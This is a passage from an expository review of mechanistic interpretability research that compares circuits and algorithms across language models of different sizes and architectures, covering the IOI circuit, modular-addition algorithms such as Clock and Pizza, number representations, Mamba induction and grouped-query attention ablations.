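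The heads missing from the Colored Objects circuit suggested why the model did so badly. On IOI, the inhibition heads use the repeated name to determine what to suppress. On Colored Objects, these heads were active but spread their signal over all the colors, including the correct one. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four middle-layer heads to make this part of the circuit behave as it does on IOI. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as the team had expected from the heads' interactions on IOI.

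That is a demanding test of a mechanistic finding, because the team used an account of one task to predict how to repair errors on another. The team calls it a proof of concept, and it does not show that the model would ever use these heads correctly without intervention. It is modest evidence about the effect of size, since the two models are from the same family and one is only about three times as large as the other.

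### Pythia across training and scale

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest comparison. It uses the Pythia models, which are useful here because their developers saved 154 checkpoints of each during training on 300 billion tokens. The team measured performance in models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and traced circuits in those up to 2.8 billion.

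They used IOI and three other simple tasks: continuing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and subject-verb agreement, which requires "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". At each checkpoint, the team estimated how much every connection in the model mattered, then looked for a circuit, the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. They chose the 80% threshold themselves.

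All models except the smallest reached about the same performance on these tasks, and they learned them at similar points in training. Name mover heads emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens, just before or as the models became able to do IOI. Increasing model size stopped helping fairly soon, and the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned IOI at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model.

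The heads themselves kept changing. In Pythia-160m, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. On the task with years, one head supplied the next item in a sequence until late in training, when it faded and another took over. The model's performance stayed level throughout.

To find out whether the algorithm stayed the same too, Tigges and colleagues reverse-engineered the IOI circuit in the finished Pythia-160m and split it into three steps. For each step, they calculated

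$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of the heads of the expected types}}{\text{effect of all heads that could act at this step}}.$$

Name mover heads and copy suppression heads determine the output in the last step, where they accounted for more than 70% of the effect. Copy suppression heads lower the score of a word the model is about to predict if that word has already occurred. For the steps that detect the repeated name and direct the name movers' attention, the share was generally above 50%. These values held steady across training, both in Pythia-160m and in the larger models. The analysis excluded Pythia-70m because it never learned IOI.

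A share of 50% could leave much of the activity unexplained. The classification was also lenient, since a head could count as a name mover by scoring just over 10% on the name-mover test. Tigges and colleagues concede that such thresholds can be arbitrary, but they applied the same ones to every checkpoint, so they should still have detected a large change in the algorithm.

The models differed in some details. Pythia-160m solved the task without duplicate token heads, while the larger models used them. Copy suppression heads, which lower the score of the correct name in GPT-2 small, helped the Pythia models because they lowered the score of the repeated name instead. The negative mover head in GPT-2 medium differed from GPT-2 small's in much the same way. Evidently, the same type of head can have opposite effects on the answer in different models.

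Larger models also used larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit was 0.72 for IOI and for subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for the task with years, and 0.6 for pronouns. These figures are rough because they compare at most six model sizes. Larger models tended to have several heads doing a job that a single head did in a small model, and the heads did not become more specialized.

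Tigges and colleagues concluded that researchers can sometimes learn about larger models by studying small ones, but they cautioned against generalizing too far. Their tasks had to be simple enough for small models, and more complex tasks might allow a greater variety of algorithms, which could change the pattern. All the models also came from one family, with the same architecture and training setup, which may be why they learned the tasks at the same time.

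### Different connections, same computation

A more recent result seems to point the other way. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models and checked which connections recurred. The connections common to all five experimental conditions recovered 71.4% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70m, but only 13.7% in Pythia-1.4b. This drop does not necessarily mean that large models have no stable circuit.

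However, the experiment tested copying from a sequence of unrelated words, not IOI, and did not compare circuits between models. The model reads five words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again, then has to predict the target. In four conditions, all the words came from a single frequency range in the training text, with a different range for each condition, from rare to very common. In the fifth, the team sampled words according to their natural frequency. They extracted three circuits per condition in each model with a tool called ACDC, which tries removing connections one at a time and leaves out those it can remove while barely changing the output.

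Bayat Makou and colleagues found different circuits for rare and common words. But when they added connections found in only one condition to the shared core of Pythia-1.4b, accuracy rose by 76 percentage points in that condition and by 73 points in the others. They call this phantom specialization, since connections that belonged to a separate mechanism should have helped mainly in their own condition, which suggests that the different circuits don't reflect separate mechanisms.

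Even repeated extractions within one condition disagreed. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21 to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the data used for the others. The likely reason is redundancy. If a model has two interchangeable routes and each extraction keeps one at random, all five extractions will keep the same route only one time in 16, so the strict overlap usually contains neither. But one of the two must appear in at least three of the five. Consistent with this, in every model larger than Pythia-70m, connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the common core and the full circuit.

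This explains the title's claim of one mechanism despite the fall to 13.7%. The team also found causal evidence for the claim by taking the activations at the final position from a prompt in one frequency range and inserting them into a prompt from another. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94% of the time. To check their methods, they trained small transformers to use a different rule for each of two cues, and their tests detected the difference. They did not look for specialization at particular token positions or in features within a component, so the claim of a single mechanism applies only to whole components and their connections.

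Counting shared connections can therefore understate the similarity between a small model and a large one, because two circuits may have few connections in common and still do the same thing. Counting shared heads can overstate it. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the components in Pythia-1.4b's common core, rather than only those ACDC had selected, the core's accuracy rose by 85 percentage points. A circuit can look nearly complete just because the test includes so much of the model.

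### Predicting the larger model's circuit

All these studies analyze each circuit separately and compare the results afterward. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to predict which components matter in a larger model from measurements in a smaller one. They first give every attention head and MLP in the small model an importance score for a task. A learned matrix $W$ then converts this list of scores, $s_S$, into a list for the large model:

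$$\hat{s}_L = s_S W, \qquad m = \sigma(\hat{s}_L).$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes each predicted score into a value between 0 and 1. This value determines how much of component $j$'s normal activation the large model retains when it reads a corrupted prompt:

$$\tilde{A}_j = m_j A_j^{\text{clean}} + (1 - m_j) A_j^{\text{corrupt}}.$$

Training adjusts $W$ to bring the large model's output close to its output on the clean prompt, and penalizes keeping too many components. If $W$ captures a real correspondence, it should also work on a task it wasn't trained on.

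Shao and colleagues tested the method on six tasks, including IOI, with models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. They scored each predicted circuit by its average faithfulness as they retained more and more components. An untrained matrix scores about 0.25. The results for multiple-choice questions show how much the outcome depended on the pair of models:

| Small to large model | Untrained matrix | Best predicted circuit | Circuit measured directly |
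|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 |

For the smallest Llama pair, prediction did as well as direct measurement. Over all six tasks, prediction averaged 0.44 even when the task was not used to fit the matrix $W$, while direct measurement averaged 0.38. Shuffling the small model's scores or the columns of $W$ generally made the predictions worse, so the method does use information about particular components. Matching layers by relative depth achieved almost nothing.

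But the prediction for the smallest Llama pair succeeded partly because direct measurement, the standard of comparison, worked poorly in the 3B model. The predicted circuit for the 8B model was hardly better in absolute terms, and it recovered only half of what direct measurement found there. Even half overstates the success, because an untrained matrix already gets 0.25. Counting only the improvement over an untrained matrix, the predictions recovered about a third of the possible gain from Llama 1B to 8B, and about 6% from Qwen 0.5B to 1.5B.

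The method had little to recover on IOI itself. In the 3B Llama model, direct measurement scored 0.28 and the prediction for an unseen task scored 0.31, but shuffled scores from the small model also reached 0.28. "Unseen" means a new task in a pair of models that the matrix $W$ has already learned to connect. An outsider could not use the method on a closed model, because training $W$ requires intervening on the large model's activations.

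*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looks for an algorithmic core instead of matching components. A core is a small subspace of a model's activations that is both sufficient and necessary for a task. For subject-verb agreement, a one-dimensional core was enough in GPT-2 small, medium and large, and in Llama-3.1 8B. The paper scores agreement from 0 (the model always prefers the wrong form) to 1 (perfect), with 0.5 as chance. The three GPT-2 models scored 0.91 to 0.93 normally, 0.975 to 0.997 with only the core, 0.22 to 0.24 without the core, and 0.04 or less when the core was flipped.

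One direction thus controls the choice between singular and plural in models of very different widths and depths. But the choice has only two options, and the cores lie late in the models, at layer 11 of 12 in GPT-2 small and layer 36 of 36 in GPT-2 large. Near the output, any model that gets agreement right must somehow distinguish "is" from "are". Finding a similar direction there doesn't show that the models identified the subject of the sentence in the same way. The same objection would apply to a core for IOI that only separated the two candidate names just before the answer.

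### What carries over, and why this is an easy case

Of the IOI findings, the algorithm carries over best, if it is described loosely: the model detects the repeated name, steers attention away from it, and copies the other name. A stricter description, in which the model discards every repeated name, is already wrong for GPT-2 small. Most types of head also carry over, although a model may lack one type or use it differently. The exact components do not carry over, since larger models spread the same job over more heads, and in Pythia-160m the job moved from one head to another during training.

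IOI was likely to transfer unusually well. Researchers can compare circuits only on tasks that both models can do, which rules out every ability that small models lack. Pythia-160m also ends up about as good at IOI as models many times its size, so a larger model has little to gain from a different solution. And the answer is always a word in the prompt, which probably limits the number of sensible algorithms. As with Trott's random seeds, a failure to transfer would have been more informative than the success, which provides little evidence about tasks that only large models can do.

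A frontier model may well solve IOI in a similar way, and this could be checked from outside because GPT-2 small tends to favor the first repeated name. When both names occur twice, a closed model with the same mechanism should assign a lower probability to the correct answer if John comes first. It would probably answer correctly in either case, so the test would work only if the developer reveals the probabilities. Even then, the evidence would be weaker than evidence from patching the heads themselves, because a different mechanism could produce the same preference.

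## Addition: one behaviour, several algorithms

Models of different sizes may solve IOI in similar ways because the task allows few solutions. Addition allows more, and researchers have analyzed small networks that add correctly using different computations. In some cases, they still disagree about which computation a network uses. Similar disagreements have arisen over addition in language models.

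### Adding numbers as angles

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. A clock face has modulus 12: nine hours after 5 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, because 14 leaves a remainder of 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add with modulus 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They concluded that the network adds $a$ and $b$ like this:

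1. The embedding, a table that converts each token into a vector, places both numbers on a circle. It stores $a$ as $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, with $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The frequency $k$ is how often the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
2. The attention heads and the MLP add the two angles, $\theta_a = w_k a$ and $\theta_b = w_k b$, by means of trigonometric identities:

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$
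$$\sin(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \sin\theta_b + \sin\theta_a \cos\theta_b$$

3. For each candidate answer $c$, the output weights compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer.
4. The network does this for several frequencies at once and adds up the scores.

On a clock face with $k = 1$, each hour takes up 30°, so 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°. Their cosines are −0.87 and 0, and their sines are 0.5 and −1. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for the sum, which are the coordinates of 60°, or 2 o'clock. The candidate 2 then scores 1, but its neighbors 1 and 3 still score 0.87. A second circle with $k = 5$, where each hour takes up 150°, again gives the candidate 2 a score of 1 but gives 1 and 3 a score of −0.87. Over both circles, the candidate 2 has a total score of 2, and the next-highest totals are 1, for the candidates 0 and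 4.

Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies. Replacing its outputs with the scores the formula predicts for these five lowered the error on unseen pairs. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

The network first memorized the training pairs, and for thousands of rounds of training it answered them perfectly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 rounds, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the circular algorithm had been forming gradually alongside the memorized answers, and that the jump came when training removed those answers. The same network therefore answered the training pairs perfectly in two ways, first from memory and later by calculation.

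### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the Clock and found that a network similar to Nanda and colleagues' seemed to use a different one. They trained one-layer networks to add modulo 59. The network with ordinary attention appeared to use the Clock. The other, whose attention was fixed to give both inputs equal weight, also placed numbers on circles, but it averaged the two points instead of adding their angles.

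On a clock face, 5 and 9 add up to 2, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 210°, halfway to the center. The midpoint between 11 and 3, which also add up to 2, lies in the opposite direction, at 30°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on this line through the center, and every other sum has its own line. The network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint, which is like finding which slice of a pizza the midpoint lies in. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the center. For example, 2 and 8 have the same midpoint as 3 and 9, although the first pair adds up to 10 and the second to 0.

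This weakness is visible in the output. On each circle, the Pizza gives candidate $c$ the score

$$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)),$$

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the inputs approach opposite sides. For each of the main circles in the network with fixed attention, this formula explained over 99% of the variation in output scores, against about 75% for the Clock formula. That network got 32.8% of the sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it one circle, and 91.4% with three. The network with ordinary attention needed only three circles to get all of them right.

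The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of $a$ by those of $b$. Attention makes this possible, because a head multiplies what it copies from one token by a weight that depends on other tokens. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which MLPs compute easily. To see what decides between the two, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with attention set to

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J,$$

where $M$ is ordinary attention, $J$ gives every token the same weight, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. Networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as $\alpha$ increased. Wider networks switched at a higher $\alpha$, which the team attributes to width benefiting the MLP more than attention. A change in size can therefore change the algorithm even though all the networks compared have perfect accuracy.

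Many of the networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers passed the team's strict test for circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms in these networks for later work.

### Rival readings of the same networks

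Modular addition combines two numbers into a third, and permutations combine in a similar way. Mathematicians call such systems groups. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained on permutations multiply matrices, and argued that this procedure applies to all finite groups. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the procedure is the Clock.

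Across seven groups, in both MLPs and transformers, the procedure appeared to stay the same while the choice of matrix representations varied. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer simple representations, but found only a loose tendency to do so. For permutations of five items, networks often learned one four-dimensional representation and neglected another that would have performed better for the same total size of weights. Transformers learned fewer representations than MLPs, despite having more parameters. Knowing the whole family of solutions would not have been enough to predict which ones a given network would learn.

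Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same architecture for permutations of five and six items, and disputed that the networks multiply matrices. If five cards are shuffled twice, the card in place 5 ends up in place 1 exactly when the first shuffle moves it to the place from which the second shuffle moves a card to place 1. One type of neuron checks this by assigning the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one shuffle, and the same values with opposite signs for the other. The two values add up to zero only if the places match. Twenty-five such checks, one for each combination of starting and final place, are enough to identify the combined shuffle. All the shuffles that move a card from place 5 to place 1 form a set called a coset, so Stander and colleagues call these coset circuits.

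A standard neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so it misses half of the mismatches, and the network needs a second neuron with reversed signs to catch the rest. If this account is right, neurons that respond equally to positive and negative inputs should do better. Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 trained networks. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the error fell, which the matrix account gave no reason to expect. They also found no sign of matrix multiplication in the neurons, except in the trivial case of tracking whether a permutation is even or odd.

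The coset account is therefore better supported for these networks. But Chughtai and colleagues had tested their account with an intervention as well as correlations. When they replaced neuron outputs with the exact matrix entries that their account predicts, the error fell by 70%. If Stander and colleagues are right, a mistaken account passed a demanding intervention test, probably because neurons that track cosets also correlate with particular matrix representations. Researchers have mostly used weaker tests on circuits in much larger language models.

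### A more abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock, the Pizza and coset circuits all implement a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a problem with a large modulus into problems with smaller ones. The sum of 5 and 9 on a clock face, for example, leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, so it is 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4, so it is 2, 6 or 10. The sum must therefore be 2, the only number in both sets.

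These sets are cosets, which require a modulus with suitable divisors. Primes such as 59 and 113 have none, so McCracken and colleagues introduce approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on a circle of a given frequency. Each neuron responds to one such set, and the correct answer is where the sets for different frequencies overlap.

The theory also says how many frequencies a network needs. If a network with modulus $n$ uses $m$ frequencies chosen at random, then with probability at least $\rho$ the correct answer beats every other answer by more than $\delta m$, provided that

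$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

With $n = 113$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, six frequencies are enough, close to the five in Nanda and colleagues' network. For a modulus 100 times as large, nine are enough. McCracken and colleagues found this logarithmic growth in trained MLPs and transformers. They also replaced neurons with fitted sine waves in networks of one to four layers, generally without reducing accuracy. They cannot explain why single-layer MLPs without trained embeddings use all of the possible frequencies, about $n/2$. They rely on Stander and colleagues' results for the extension to permutations, and did not test the many groups in between.

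*On the geometry and topology of representations*, by several of the same researchers, goes further, saying that the Clock does not arise in practice. It reexamines a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues published. In both, the inputs to a group of MLP neurons with the same frequency lie almost entirely on the same flat disc, the one formed by adding points on a circle. But Zhong and colleagues had distinguished the two networks largely by their outputs, which depended far more on the distance between $a$ and $b$ in the Pizza network. Both findings can be true if the networks process the same disc differently later on.

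Whether the abstract description supports universality depends on what one wants to predict. The description is testable, since it would have failed if the neurons had not fit sine waves or if the number of frequencies had grown in proportion to the modulus. But it does not predict which frequencies a network will use or which sums will be hard for it. The Pizza description predicts trouble with inputs on opposite sides of the circle, whereas the abstract one fits networks whether or not they have this weakness. A sufficiently abstract description would fit all correct networks simply because they are correct. Outsiders who can only test a closed model by its errors need the details that abstraction leaves out.

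### Three accounts of addition in language models

Language models mostly do ordinary addition, which they learn from general text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) nevertheless looked for the Clock in three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles on which numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. In one model, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn the helices for $a$ and $b$ into a helix for $a + b$, which later layers use to produce the answer. At some layers, the nine-parameter helix fit the activations better than a general-purpose statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

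The helix for $a + b$ also causally affects the output, which Kantamneni and Tegmark take as compelling evidence for the Clock. It is good evidence that the models use circles to add. But the Pizza also produces the angle of $a + b$ before its final step, so finding that angle doesn't show how a model computed it.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion, that addition does not rely on an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues examined individual neurons and found a collection of simple heuristics, each of which recognizes some pattern in the numbers and makes certain answers more likely. For example, they classified one neuron in layer 30 as favoring answers between 4 and 6. Although no single neuron can add, the heuristics together favor the correct sum.

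In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model that the company describes as lightweight. They found two parallel pathways. For a sum such as 36 + 59, one pathway estimates the answer's approximate size, while the other determines from the 6 and the 9 that it ends in 5. Together these give 95, the only number ending in 5 near the estimate.

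| Account | Models | What the researchers examined | How the models add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3.1-8B | Mainly activations of whole layers | By combining helices |
| Nikankin and colleagues | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B | Individual neurons | By many simple heuristics |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features and the connections between them | By a rough estimate and an exact last digit |

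The accounts are more compatible than they sound. A circle that repeats every 10 steps carries the last digit, and the straight part of the helix carries the approximate size, so a helix contains the information that both of Claude's pathways need. A neuron that reads a helix could look like a heuristic when studied alone, because it would respond to a range of numbers or to a particular last digit. Claude's method also resembles McCracken and colleagues' abstract algorithm, in that Claude finds the answer where an exact set and an approximate set overlap, though McCracken and colleagues did not study language models.

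Both studies of open models include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models cannot explain why one study reports an algorithm and the other reports none. At least that part of the disagreement comes from the methods and from how orderly a computation must be before researchers call it an algorithm. The question is harder to settle for Claude because outsiders cannot fit a helix to its activations or sort its neurons into heuristics. Claude's two pathways may be a real difference from the open models, or Anthropic's method might also find them in GPT-J.

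### Number representations across model families

More recent studies compare how models represent numbers, which is easier than comparing how they add. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) measured whether numbers with similar embeddings in one model also have similar embeddings in another. Number embeddings matched better than those of randomly chosen tokens, both within and across model families, although Microsoft's Phi models matched the others less well.

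*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found periodic patterns in the number embeddings of every pretrained model it examined, including GPT-2, Llama-4 and DeepSeek-V3. The patterns repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. But counts of how often each number appears in the training text have the same periods, presumably because people write round numbers more often. A shared pattern of this kind is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

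To find out whether a model could use the pattern, Fu and colleagues tested whether a linear classifier could predict a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 85 with embeddings from a transformer with 300 million parameters. It scored no better than chance with embeddings from an LSTM, an older type of network, trained on the same text, even though the LSTM's pattern with period 10 was stronger.

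Their proof that this can happen uses a model that stores each number as the sum of its digits. Numbers that end in 7 then have a higher average than those that end in 6, which is enough to produce a periodic pattern. But 37, 46 and 55 are all stored as 10, so the last digit can't be recovered from the stored value. In general, a classifier can separate groups only if they differ from each other by more than the numbers within each group do.

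Transformers need more than number frequencies to pass this test. When Fu and colleagues replaced each number in the training text with another drawn at random in proportion to its frequency, the periodic pattern remained but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. With intact text and suitable training, classification was nearly perfect for all three periods in models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. This is unusually good evidence that models of different sizes share a representation, and it makes a similar representation in a closed model quite likely. We still wouldn't know how the closed model uses that representation, since the Clock and Pizza algorithms both start from circles.

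### What a network trained only on arithmetic can show

Ordinary addition can involve modular addition when a model splits numbers into several tokens. Suppose a model stores numbers in three-digit tokens and adds 451,234 and 111,900. The last token of the answer is 134, the remainder when 234 + 900 is divided by 1,000. Fu and colleagues found that models trained from scratch on sums with several tokens per number developed circular representations. When every number fit into one token, the outcome depended on the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the weights during training.

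Language models can also acquire such representations without being trained on sums, from how numbers occur alongside words and other numbers in ordinary text. A toy network and a language model may therefore acquire the same representation in different ways, and the language model may use it for many things besides addition. Fu and colleagues criticize earlier work, including that of Nanda and colleagues, for inferring too much from periodic patterns. This criticism applies more strongly to language models than to Nanda and colleagues' own network, because they also removed frequencies from that network and measured how much its performance suffered.

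A small transformer trained only on arithmetic can prove that a network is able to add by combining angles. It can also give researchers a hypothesis to test in larger models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark credit Nanda and colleagues with the idea they tested. It is much weaker evidence that a particular language model adds this way, because attention and width affected which algorithm appeared even among toy networks. It cannot show that a language model has stopped relying on memorized sums. In Nanda and colleagues' network, a training penalty on large weights removed the memorized answers, and without such a constraint the network did not grok at all.

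## The same tasks in other architectures

In toy networks, changing the attention mechanism was enough to switch the addition algorithm from the Pizza to the Clock. GPT-2 and Pythia use the attention of the original transformer, but many newer open models modify it, and some replace it. If circuits depend on such design choices, a finding about Pythia may not carry over even to a newer model of the same size.

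### Three ways to use earlier tokens

An attention head computes a key and a value at every position. The key describes what the position contains, and the value is the information that the head can pass on. At the current position, the head also computes a query and compares it with all the keys. In the Aunt Sally example, the induction head's query at the second "Aunt" matches the key at "Sally", and the value there carries "Sally". For head $i$, with $d$ the length of the key vectors,

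$$\mathrm{Attn}_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_i^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_i.$$

In standard multi-head attention, which Pythia uses, every head has its own queries, keys and values. While generating text, the model has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, and these take up a lot of space when there are many heads. Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several query heads share one set of keys and values. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads per layer but only four sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set. The heads in a group can still attend to different positions, but at any given position they all read the same values.

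Mamba, a state-space model, has no attention heads. Each layer keeps a state of fixed size and updates it at every token:

$$h_i = F_a(c_i)\circ h_{i-1} + F_b(c_i).$$

Here $c_i$ is the new input, $F_a$ determines how much of each part of the old state is kept, and $F_b$ determines what the layer adds. Before the update, a short convolution mixes each token with the three before it. A transformer can attend to any earlier token in its context, whereas Mamba can use only what remains in its state.

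### Matching features in Mamba and Pythia

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that found the IOI circuit, compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M in *Towards Universality*. The two models are similar in size, share a tokenizer and were trained on the same dataset. The team trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after each layer of both models, then ran a million tokens of web text through the models. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's features for the one whose activity correlated with it most strongly.

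The best correlation between a Pythia feature and any Mamba feature averaged 0.74. The same comparison gave 0.76 between Pythia and a second Pythia trained from another random seed, and 0.81 when the team only trained new autoencoders on the original Pythia. Mamba therefore falls 0.26 short of a perfect match, and retraining the autoencoders accounts for 0.19 of that, the new seed for 0.05, and the change of architecture for only 0.02. The true effect of architecture may be a little larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each match had twice as many candidates.

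Features also tended to match at the same relative depth. However, most of the pairs with correlations near 1 respond to single tokens, such as a particular punctuation mark, and any two models that read the same tokens could be expected to have such features. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and they also matched less well between the two Pythia seeds. The complex features matter more for capacity claims, since planning or tracking beliefs must involve more than recognizing single tokens.

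A later paper, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026), reports that 99.98% of Mamba-130M's features align with a feature of Pythia-70M. This figure is much weaker evidence than it sounds. The team measured overlap, which is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. They counted anything above 0.35 as aligned, a threshold they chose after seeing the data, and the best pair reached only 0.41. They also had no baseline from random pairs, and two unrelated features that were each active on half of all tokens would overlap by a third.

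### Induction without attention heads

Wang and colleagues also used path patching to look for an induction circuit in Mamba. On the Aunt Sally text, their account of the circuit works like this:

1. At "baked", the convolution in layer 17 combines "Aunt" and "Sally", and the layer writes the pair into its state.
2. The state carries the pair forward to the second "Aunt".
3. There, the model uses "Aunt" to retrieve "Sally" and raises its score as the next token.

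When the team replaced layer 17's state with the state from a text that had a different word in place of "Sally", the correct token's score fell by 8 to 10 points on the logit scale. This held whether the two occurrences of the first word were 8 or 128 tokens apart. Replacing any other layer's state lowered the score by not much more than 2 points at most.

Mamba uses the same algorithm as a transformer, with a convolution in place of the previous-token head. The convolution acts before the state update in the same layer. One layer can therefore perform both steps, much as in the one-layer transformers that Olsson and colleagues modified to give each head access to the preceding token.

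The main difference is that a transformer stores the link between "Aunt" and "Sally" at "Sally", while Mamba stores it at the next token, "baked". Mamba's convolution would have allowed it to store the link at "Sally" too, and Wang and colleagues do not know why it doesn't. On IOI, they also found that information about each name entered the state one token late. Patching the input to the state at "Sally" had almost no effect, so a researcher who used the transformer circuit as a guide and tried only that position could have concluded that Mamba had no induction circuit.

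### Does grouped-query attention concentrate circuits?

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, makes a stronger claim about architecture, that the type of attention predicts how many heads a circuit uses better than model size does. The study compares three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. Venkatesh removed heads one after another, starting with the most important, until a model had lost 80% of its performance on a task. The table gives the number of ablations this took:

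| Task | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Induction | over 20 | 22 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Factual recall | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The recall figures are for facts that every model in the same family knew. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper reports eight ablations in its text but one in its table. Pythia-160M could not do the induction task at all in this test, which is odd because *Reading Without a Reader* found in-context copying in that model.

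The head counts for the two families are not directly comparable. Venkatesh ablated heads by setting their values to zero, which in Qwen2.5 disables every query head that shares those values. One ablation therefore disables six or seven query heads in Qwen2.5 but only one in Pythia. On IOI, this is enough to cancel Qwen2.5's apparent advantage. On induction, the six ablations in Qwen2.5-1.5B could have disabled up to 36 query heads, more than the 22 in Pythia-1.4B. Only the difference in factual recall is too large to explain this way.

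### Damage in the first layer

Most of the remaining difference depends on layer 0, the model's first layer. The most important head for factual recall is in layer 4 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but in layer 0 in the two larger models. Removing all attention in layer 0 reduced accuracy by 36% in the 0.5B model, 97% in the 1.5B model and 93% in the 7B model. On IOI, the most important head also moved to layer 0, from layer 23. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition, but three model sizes are too few to tell a sudden change from a gradual one.

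Every later layer uses what layer 0 adds to the residual stream. If a researcher sets part of that to zero, later layers receive activations unlike any in training, and almost any task could fail. A failure therefore doesn't show that layer 0 performs the computation specific to that task. Venkatesh's results suggest general damage. In both larger models, the same shared set of keys and values in layer 0 was the most important one for IOI and for factual recall, although tracking names in a sentence has little in common with recalling the capital of France.

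As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no harm. A better control would be to remove the critical set from layer 0 and measure how well the model still predicts ordinary text. If the model also fails at that, the experiment has found a part the whole model needs rather than a circuit for recalling facts. Qwen2.5 relied on the same heads for easy and hard facts, while Pythia's top heads changed, and Venkatesh considers Qwen2.5's stability useful for safety monitoring. But a part that every task needs would be just as stable, and monitoring it would reveal little about any particular task.

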